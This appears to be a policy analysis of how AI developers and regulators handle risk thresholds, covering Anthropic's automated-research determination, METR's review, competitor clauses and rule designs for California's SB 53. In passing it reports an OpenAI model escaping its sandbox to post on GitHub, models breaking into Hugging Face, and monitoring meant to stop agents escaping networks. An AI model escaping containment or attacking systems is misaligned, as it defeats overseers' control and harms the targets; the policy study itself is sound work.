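Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again on 8 July. The July version clarifies that steady or slowing progress does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic reasoned that a steady trend might continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway improvement. The timing looks convenient because METR used 15 July, a week after the revision, as the date for judging whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. However, the later disagreement was mostly about whether the pace had doubled, which the revision did not decide.

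| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic or METR concluded |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration at less than double |
| 22 September | Anthropic found no sustained doubling due to AI when it released Opus 5.5 |
| 26 October | Anthropic warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | Anthropic added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
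| 5 November | METR estimated that progress was running at about twice its earlier rate |
| 9 November | Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models |

The August report is the best evidence of understatement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just under two and called a higher overall figure plausible, although Anthropic thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed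 the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking that it had not. "Less than double" was therefore defensible, but "about double" would have been more informative.

METR's later estimate of 1.97 is imprecise. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, and reports METR's view that AI probably caused most of the increase. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who personally thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

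Outsiders can't fully check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where it had relied on redacted material. This protects against a company suppressing an unwelcome conclusion, but readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence that, by METR's own account, had several plausible interpretations.

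The findings of 9 and 10 November are consistent. Anthropic's judgment about Mythos 5.2 concerned one model, as Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, while its announcement to investors concerned the company's expected rate of progress. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, though it had not seen Anthropic's internal evidence in the same depth when it reached that view. Mowshowitz objected to the decision on Mythos 5.2 because METR had just estimated that research at Anthropic was going about twice as fast.

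Anthropic declared the threshold met on a forecast when it could still have cited an uncertain estimate, which is the opposite of avoiding knowledge. But it also had other incentives to make the declaration. It was preparing to sell shares, and securities law punishes companies that mislead investors. Investors may also value a company more highly if its AI speeds up its own research. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. METR's finding was already national news, covered in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) and by other outlets, although three days before METR published, Anthropic had warned investors that the threshold was close.

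The determination also commits Anthropic to fairly little. Anthropic's policy recommends security that could withstand the strongest plausible attackers, but at this threshold the company itself plans to fund research into such security. It also plans to log its critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behavior by staff or models. Its risk reports must go to an outside reviewer if the public versions omit important information, but METR was already reviewing them before the determination. Anthropic said it was still working out the implications. Companies can more easily admit to crossing a threshold when the consequences are mild, but the admission then does less for safety.

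### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI has given GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra its highest cybersecurity rating, Critical. AISI supported this rating in December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, reporting that both models took over its hardest simulated company network without help in every run they completed. AISI switched off the models' safeguards for these runs, no defenders were active, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

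OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the top cyber rating, which a company trying to avoid safeguards would not choose. But a low rating would have been difficult to defend, because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and the top rating did not keep the model off the market. It may even attract some customers, since companies will pay for a model that is good at finding flaws in their own software. Dangerous biological knowledge has far fewer legitimate buyers, so the cyber rating is weak evidence of whether a developer would be as candid about a biological danger.

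### When rivals have weaker safeguards

A company's framework can also make its safeguards depend on those of its competitors. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

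Anthropic made a related change in February 2026. Some of what it now recommends to the whole industry it had previously presented as its own commitments, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. The company still promises to keep at least its ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, whatever competitors do. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by the person who led the policy's rewrite, explains that Anthropic could always revise its commitments and had warned that it might do so if other developers lacked similar ones.

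Anthropic's current promises about competitors cover three situations:

- If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If all rivals with such models have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed them and delay if necessary.
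- If one rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these promises requires a delay when a close rival is careless, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider one in other cases too. One firm's weak safety practices can therefore give another a reason to do less. Suppose three developers have safeguards scored at 8, 5 and 2 out of 10. If each may fall to just above its weakest rival, the first two can both drop to about 3. If each must instead match the best safeguard it can feasibly copy, the weaker two should move towards 8. Anthropic's promise to copy better safeguards pushes towards the second outcome.

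The argument for such clauses is that when a careful company stops alone, the least careful companies set the pace, and the pause does little good if the same danger is available elsewhere. This is convincing for some risks. If a rival's unguarded model will explain how to make a known poison, strict filters on other models protect fewer people. The argument is much weaker for dangers inside the company. Monitoring that stops an AI agent from escaping OpenAI's network is just as useful if another developer has no monitoring.

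Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a comparison with its rivals if it uses their behavior to justify going ahead when the industry's overall risk is high. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent oversight body, must both approve the risk report. These steps make the argument harder to use casually. But developers keep many of their safeguards secret, so a company may not know how careful its rivals are, and it has an incentive to assume they are careless.

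### Developers with no framework

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was not one of them and had published no framework with such thresholds when it released its R1 model in January 2025, so it had no public threshold to cross. METR could challenge Anthropic's public claim that the acceleration was less than twofold only because Anthropic had defined the threshold, measured its progress and shared the results. Such criticism falls mostly on the developers that disclose the most, which gives others a reason to disclose less.

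California's law takes this advantage away from large developers but not from smaller ones. It also penalizes a company for breaking its own framework, so a company that writes precise thresholds takes on more legal risk than one that writes vague ones. Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate document from its voluntary policy. In February, it rewrote the voluntary policy, replacing fixed lists of controls with broader arguments and with goals it does not treat as hard commitments. The law probably wasn't the main cause, even though it had taken effect less than two months earlier, because the person who led the rewrite had been pushing for the change for about a year. Anthropic says it made the change because fixed lists proved too rigid and one company cannot make the whole industry safe.

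Reputation and customers also encourage developers to test, but more for some risks than for others. A large business that wants to give an AI agent access to its systems has good reason to ask how the developer tested it for sabotage and hacking. It has less reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon, because the harm would fall on other people. Car buyers who could not see the nitrogen oxides in their exhaust were in a similar position.

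## Which rule designs weaken these incentives, and at what cost?

Lawmakers can change how much a developer gains by staying small, training less or testing badly, though they cannot make customers care about harm to strangers. Seven rule designs could reduce those gains. Governments have tried most of them, and each has a drawback.

### Replacing the jump with a slope

Lawmakers can soften a notch by raising the cost of compliance gradually, but doing so in several small steps helps less than one might expect. In the earlier example, a duty costing 50 above size 90 held back firms of types 90 to 100. Suppose lawmakers split it into four duties costing 12.5 each, starting at sizes 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each duty holds back a range of √(2 × 12.5) = 5 types, but there are four ranges, so twice as many firms stop early, though they give up less profit. The table assumes one firm for every unit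 of type.

| How the cost of 50 arrives | Firms held back | Most that any firm shrinks | Total profit given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once at size 90 | 10 | 10 | 167 |
| In four steps of 12.5 | 20 | 5 | 83 |
| Smoothly, by 1 per unit from 90 to 140 | about 50 | 1 | 25 |

The smooth version affects the most firms, but each only slightly. Its drawback is that firms between 90 and 140 pay only part of the cost, so they presumably do only part of the safety work.

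A phase-in also has to apply to the burden that firms are avoiding. When Finland phased in its VAT in 2004, firms kept clustering below the limit because the paperwork still arrived all at once. Safety frameworks are hard to phase in for the same reason, since a developer can't usefully write part of one. Lawmakers could more easily phase in audits, for example by requiring them every four years at first and every year for the largest developers. Phasing in duties over time is riskier, because a developer can grow faster than its duties, as Silicon Valley Bank did.

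Making obligations rise gradually does not stop a company from splitting itself up to reduce them. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, some observers worry that companies will train models with just under 10^26 operations or structure themselves to stay below the $500 million revenue threshold. The state laws already combine the revenue of companies under common control, which blocks the simplest way to get under that threshold by splitting up.

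The burden of counting affiliates' revenue falls on small companies that have large affiliates. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, warns that affiliates could include major investors. If they did, a startup with $20 million in revenue could become a large developer when a cloud company bought a stake. California's definition depends on control, so a minority stake should not usually have this effect, but an investor with several board seats might hesitate.

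### Several triggers and a power to designate

A company can plan around a single number more easily than around several. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) compares four kinds of threshold.

| What the threshold measures | Example from another field | When a developer knows the figure | Assessment by Bommasani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company, such as its headcount | US employers with at most 10 staff can skip some injury records | At any time | Generally undesirable, because small companies can build influential models |
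| The cost of the model, such as training compute | Plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year need a permit | Before training | Useful as a first filter, but not alone |
| The model's abilities | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | After development | Promising, if people can agree which tests to trust |
| Its impact, such as its number of users | The Digital Services Act's 45 million users | After release | Promising, but developers of open models may not know who uses them |

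They also found that company-level tests can bring in large firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. They mainly advise choosing a threshold that matches the purpose of the rule. A law meant to protect startups can use revenue, while a law meant to prevent misuse should look at what models can do. They also want officials to be able to replace the measure as well as update the number. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), its comments on an early draft, the legal research group LawAI agreed that exact figures are the most likely to become obsolete, partly because of distillation.

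Adding triggers makes a rule harder to avoid only if meeting any one of them imposes the duties. California's heavier duties apply only to developers that exceed both 10^26 training operations and $500 million in revenue, so a developer can avoid them by staying below either threshold. If exceeding one were enough, a developer would have to stay below both, but the law would also cover some companies that have high revenue and have not trained such large models.

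Letting a regulator designate which organizations are covered goes further, because staying below a numerical threshold then no longer guarantees an exemption. The European Commission has this power over AI models and used a similar one when it designated Pornhub. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have given the attorney general a similar power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators removed this to answer opponents' concerns and instead had the technology department make yearly recommendations. The opponents had a point, since a developer cannot budget for duties that an official may impose at any time, but a legislature will rarely react as fast as an official could.

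Under some proposals, the law would first cover the developers that spend the most, then expand automatically if a mid-sized developer matched their models' abilities, someone released a capable open-weight model, or misuse came to light. This would cover efficient small developers that compute and revenue thresholds miss. But developers would again have a reason not to test their models, unless someone else runs the tests. Bommasani and colleagues note that outsiders can repeat a risk evaluation. They also cite an earlier New York policy on AI as evidence that companies may widely ignore a rule if they alone decide whether it covers them.

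### A few duties for everyone

Nobody can escape a universal duty by staying small. Incident reporting works well as a universal duty because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, it costs a company something only when an incident happens. Moving duties into a common baseline also shrinks the remaining notch. In the earlier example, heavier duties costing $5 million a year gave developers a reason to stop at $500 million in sales if they would otherwise have reached up to $525 million. If $2 million of that cost applied to everyone, the range would end at $515 million. But that $2 million would take two-thirds of the revenue of a startup with $3 million in sales, so baseline duties have to be cheap.

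California already requires every frontier developer to report incidents. In November 2026 the state proposed a much larger baseline, described in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Under the recommendations, the state would set standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and widen incident reporting. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Requiring independent testing of every company, regardless of size, would recreate the fixed-cost problem that exemptions are meant to solve.

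Protecting whistleblowers is another cheap baseline duty, and it can help expose avoidance. An engineer may know that managers halved a testing budget to keep a model below a capability threshold. That breaks company policy but perhaps no law, and many whistleblower statutes protect only reports of illegal conduct. Bommasani and colleagues suggest covering a broader range of good-faith reports. They add that covering contractors would improve accountability but require companies to set up more reporting channels. Whistleblower protection does not help when nobody at a company knows of a danger because the company avoided learning about it.

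Reporting has the same weakness. Compliance has been low even with some mandatory systems, such as those for reactions to vaccines, and a company can report only what it is equipped to notice. Regulators also need staff to read the reports. Handling mandatory incident reports is estimated to cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow definition of an incident, so that trivial reports do not bury the serious ones. The definition in California's SB 53 was narrow enough to leave out the attack on Hugging Face. They also recommend reviewing the reporting criteria regularly, but SB 53's yearly review does not cover those criteria.

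### Duties that lapse on proof

REACH applies a duty by default for a fixed list of tests, and Anthropic's old rule on stronger safeguards worked similarly. In the earlier example, every firm tested because testing cost 11 on average, while a firm that did not test kept a duty costing 50.

The arithmetic holds only if a test can clear a product. If no test can, a firm that tests pays 1 for the test and 50 for the duty, while one that does not test pays only 50. The default then gives firms a small reason not to test. This may already be a problem for the most capable AI models, as METR found with Claude Mythos 5. A default duty works better for dangers that tests can still rule out, and for models well behind the frontier.

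The other weakness is that firms prefer a test that misses dangers. Bommasani and colleagues suggest a version that partly avoids this, in which a developer that did enough testing before release and published a summary could be exempt from mandatory incident reporting. Because the exemption would depend on doing the testing rather than on getting a good result, a developer would lose less by looking hard for dangers. But the exemption would reduce information about what happens after release, when users find the dangers that testers missed. Less frequent audits might be a better reward.

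Someone must also judge the proof. If the judge is slow, the exit is of little use, and the EPA's backlog of chemical reviews shows how easily that happens. If the judge is too trusting, the result may resemble the banks' optimistic risk models.

### Leniency for firms that look and report

In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency adopted its Audit Policy to encourage companies to search for their own violations. To qualify for relief, a company must discover a violation voluntarily, disclose it promptly, correct it quickly and prevent it from recurring, according to the EPA. Stafford's *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* explains that the agency eliminates or reduces civil penalties for violations found through a documented audit and corrected within 60 days. The relief applies to the part of a penalty based on the violation's seriousness.

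Leniency has a limited effect because a company that knows it is breaking a rule must still pay for the repair if it discloses the violation.

| Violation | Cost of fixing it | Fine if caught | Chance of being caught | Expected cost of silence | Cost of disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking tank | 40 | 200 | 5% | 12 | 40 |
| Leaking tank | 40 | 200 | 30% | 72 | 40 |
| Missing form | 1 | 50 | 5% | 2.55 | 1 |

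The factory reports the missing form either way, but reports the leak only if inspectors are likely to find it. The evidence roughly fits this. Companies disclosed different kinds of violations to the EPA from those inspectors found, and seem not to have reported many significant ones. Some researchers suspect that companies reported minor violations to distract inspectors. Facilities were also more likely to disclose after a recent inspection or prosecution, although this link did not appear in research on whole companies.

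It is less certain whether the policy made anything cleaner. A summary of EPA-funded research says studies suggest that it did not improve compliance rates. However, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) found that regulators inspected firms less after a disclosure, and that these firms then improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter treatment seemed deserved. But firms that volunteer may already be trying to improve.

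Several states offered companies more than the EPA did, by letting them keep audit results privileged or granting them immunity. Stoner and Miller (1999), in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*, reported on a survey of facilities that found these laws had no effect on how much companies audited themselves or disclosed. Both worked for the EPA, which had its own competing policy, but they did not conduct the survey.

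Leniency also requires regulators to review the disclosures. According to Kirkland's *EPA to Increase Review of Voluntary Self-Disclosures of Violations*, the EPA's inspector general concluded in June 2022 that the agency lacked adequate controls to check whether electronic disclosures qualified for relief or to spot crimes or imminent hazards among them, so a company could have reported a serious danger without anyone acting on it.

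In the United States, a pilot who drifts off course can report it to an agency that cannot suspend a license. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, and collects confidential reports of safety incidents. The system also offers reporters limited immunity.

Bommasani and colleagues think reporting systems work best when the reporter and the regulator both want to prevent the harm. Pilots share this interest because they are on the plane. An AI developer shares it when its own systems are at risk, but less so when its model might help a stranger make a weapon. A confidential channel might bring in reports of near misses, such as the OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub. Any immunity should cover fines only. If a report also protected the developer from lawsuits, victims could not recover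 their losses from the developer, which would have less reason to prevent the next attack.

### Helping small firms comply

Governments can also lower the fixed cost of compliance, so that fewer small firms need an exemption. In Bradford's example, a fixed cost of $10,000 made it sensible to exempt firms with fewer than 100 employees. If a free public toolkit saved each firm $6,000, the break-even size would fall to 40. The rule could then cover firms with 40 to 99 employees, which would learn something about their risks.

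SB 53 creates a consortium to set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Access to computing matters because thorough tests are expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used $400,000 worth of tokens, covered by credits from OpenAI. A startup with $5 million in revenue would spend 8% of it on one such investigation.

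In the AI Act's regulatory sandboxes, a company develops its system under an authority's supervision. If it follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it faces no administrative fines, though it remains liable for damage. This reduces the penalty for revealing a weakness to the authority. It is too early to say whether sandboxes raise safety maturity, because the duties for high-risk systems that they prepare companies for do not yet apply.

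Help is voluntary, so careless companies may not ask for it. People could also use public computing clusters to develop more capable models unless the clusters' managers check what they run. An official who has coached a company through a regulatory sandbox may find it awkward to penalize its product later.

### Checking the numbers

Every threshold relies on a figure that the company usually supplies. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and predicts that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

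Training compute may be among the easiest figures in AI rules to check. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations science brief, names it as one of the most promising things to verify, since researchers cannot yet reliably verify a model's inner workings. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research center, gives two ways to estimate it. One is the calculation from chips and running time described earlier, and the other uses the model's size and the amount of training data.

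An auditor can check a developer's declared training compute against its cloud invoices. Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold, for a model with 150 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens. Those figures are consistent, because training a simple language model takes about six operations per parameter per token. But the invoices show 10,000 chips running for 30 days, enough for 1.3 × 10^25 operations. The auditor can then ask whether the difference comes from failed runs and idle chips or from training that the developer left out. Finding a training run that nobody declared is harder, and Erben and colleagues suggest monitoring large computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers.

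Auditors also need rules about what to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends leaving out work done only to reduce risks to society. That would fix the flaw in the FRONTIER Act, under which a new security program can push a developer into a higher tier, but it would also give developers a reason to label ordinary work as safety work.

California is building a market for outside checks. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. In 2026 they passed SB 813, which sets up certification for independent verification organizations by 2028, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the law's basic approach. Companies hold most of the expertise,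 so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and has public bodies verify their claims. Singer and colleagues argue that early choices will shape the system for years, including which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports. They also want California to strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

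Investigations will be hard to make independent while developers pay for them and few people know how to conduct them. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one writer has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves show how small the field is, but they are not a sign that the report is biased.

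Where verification is weak, lawmakers can limit how much an organization gains from reporting a false figure, as the output floor did for banks. Requiring a minimum set of safeguards for every frontier model, whatever its test results, would reduce what a developer gains from a test that understates its model's danger. It would also require developers of harmless models to adopt safeguards they don't need.

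### Which design for which cause?

The right design depends on what sets the duty, because each kind of threshold invites a different response.

| What sets the duty | How an organization avoids it | Designs that help most | Designs that help least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Stops growing, understates its size or splits up | Phase-in, counting affiliates, help with fixed costs | Leniency for self-reporting |
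| Activity, such as compute or tonnage | Does slightly less or counts less | Independent checks, several triggers, designation | Whistleblower protection, if the company really did less |
| Measured danger | Tests weakly or not at all | Duty by default, outside testing | Phase-in |
| Knowledge | Does not look | Leniency, baseline duties, help with testing | Counting affiliates |

Some of these designs conflict. Confidential reporting encourages candor but deprives customers, researchers and rival developers of information they need to judge a company's claims. A phase-in helps because companies can predict it, whereas a power to designate discourages planned avoidance by making duties unpredictable. Regular updates keep a threshold relevant, but the ratchet effect returns if officials tighten it whenever a developer shows that something is feasible. Officials can reduce this effect by drawing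 on the whole industry's results, so that no developer's results alone raise its standard.

A duty that applies by default depends most heavily on the other rule designs. It gives companies a strong reason to obtain a clean result, so without independent testers it mostly rewards companies that are good at producing one.

### California's law under two designs

Suppose California rewrote SB 53 so that the heavier duties applied to any developer of general-purpose models that earned over $500 million, spent over $1 billion a year on AI research, or had a model in which a state-approved tester found a dangerous ability. The state could test any model on the market.

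Alternatively, it could apply the heavier duties by default to every model above 10^25 operations, whatever the company's size, until a state-approved tester showed that the model was far from dangerous.

| Developer | SB 53 now | Several triggers | Duty by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million in revenue, 2 × 10^26 operations, excellent at finding software flaws | Light duties | Heavier, once a tester finds the ability | Heavier |
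| The same company with a model that has no dangerous abilities | Light duties | Light duties | Heavier until a test clears the model |
| $20 billion in revenue, no model above 9 × 10^25 operations | No duties | Heavier | Heavier until tests clear its models |
| 40 staff who distilled a leading model with 10^24 operations and kept its hacking skill | No duties | Heavier, once the state tests the model | No duties |
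| $600 million in revenue, only small and harmless models | No duties | Heavier | No duties |

Using several triggers burdens the last company for no good reason and lets the first company keep its light duties until someone tests its model. Under the default version, delay hurts the first company, so it would want a tester as soon as possible. But this version misses the 40-person developer because its coverage still depends on compute. Adding a power to designate would close that gap.

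The default version would need far more testing. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies about 37 new models a year above 10^25 operations through 2028. If each examination used as many tokens as METR's inquiry, the tokens would cost about $15 million a year, which the industry could easily afford. Finding the testers would be harder, since California does not expect to certify its first verifiers until 2028.
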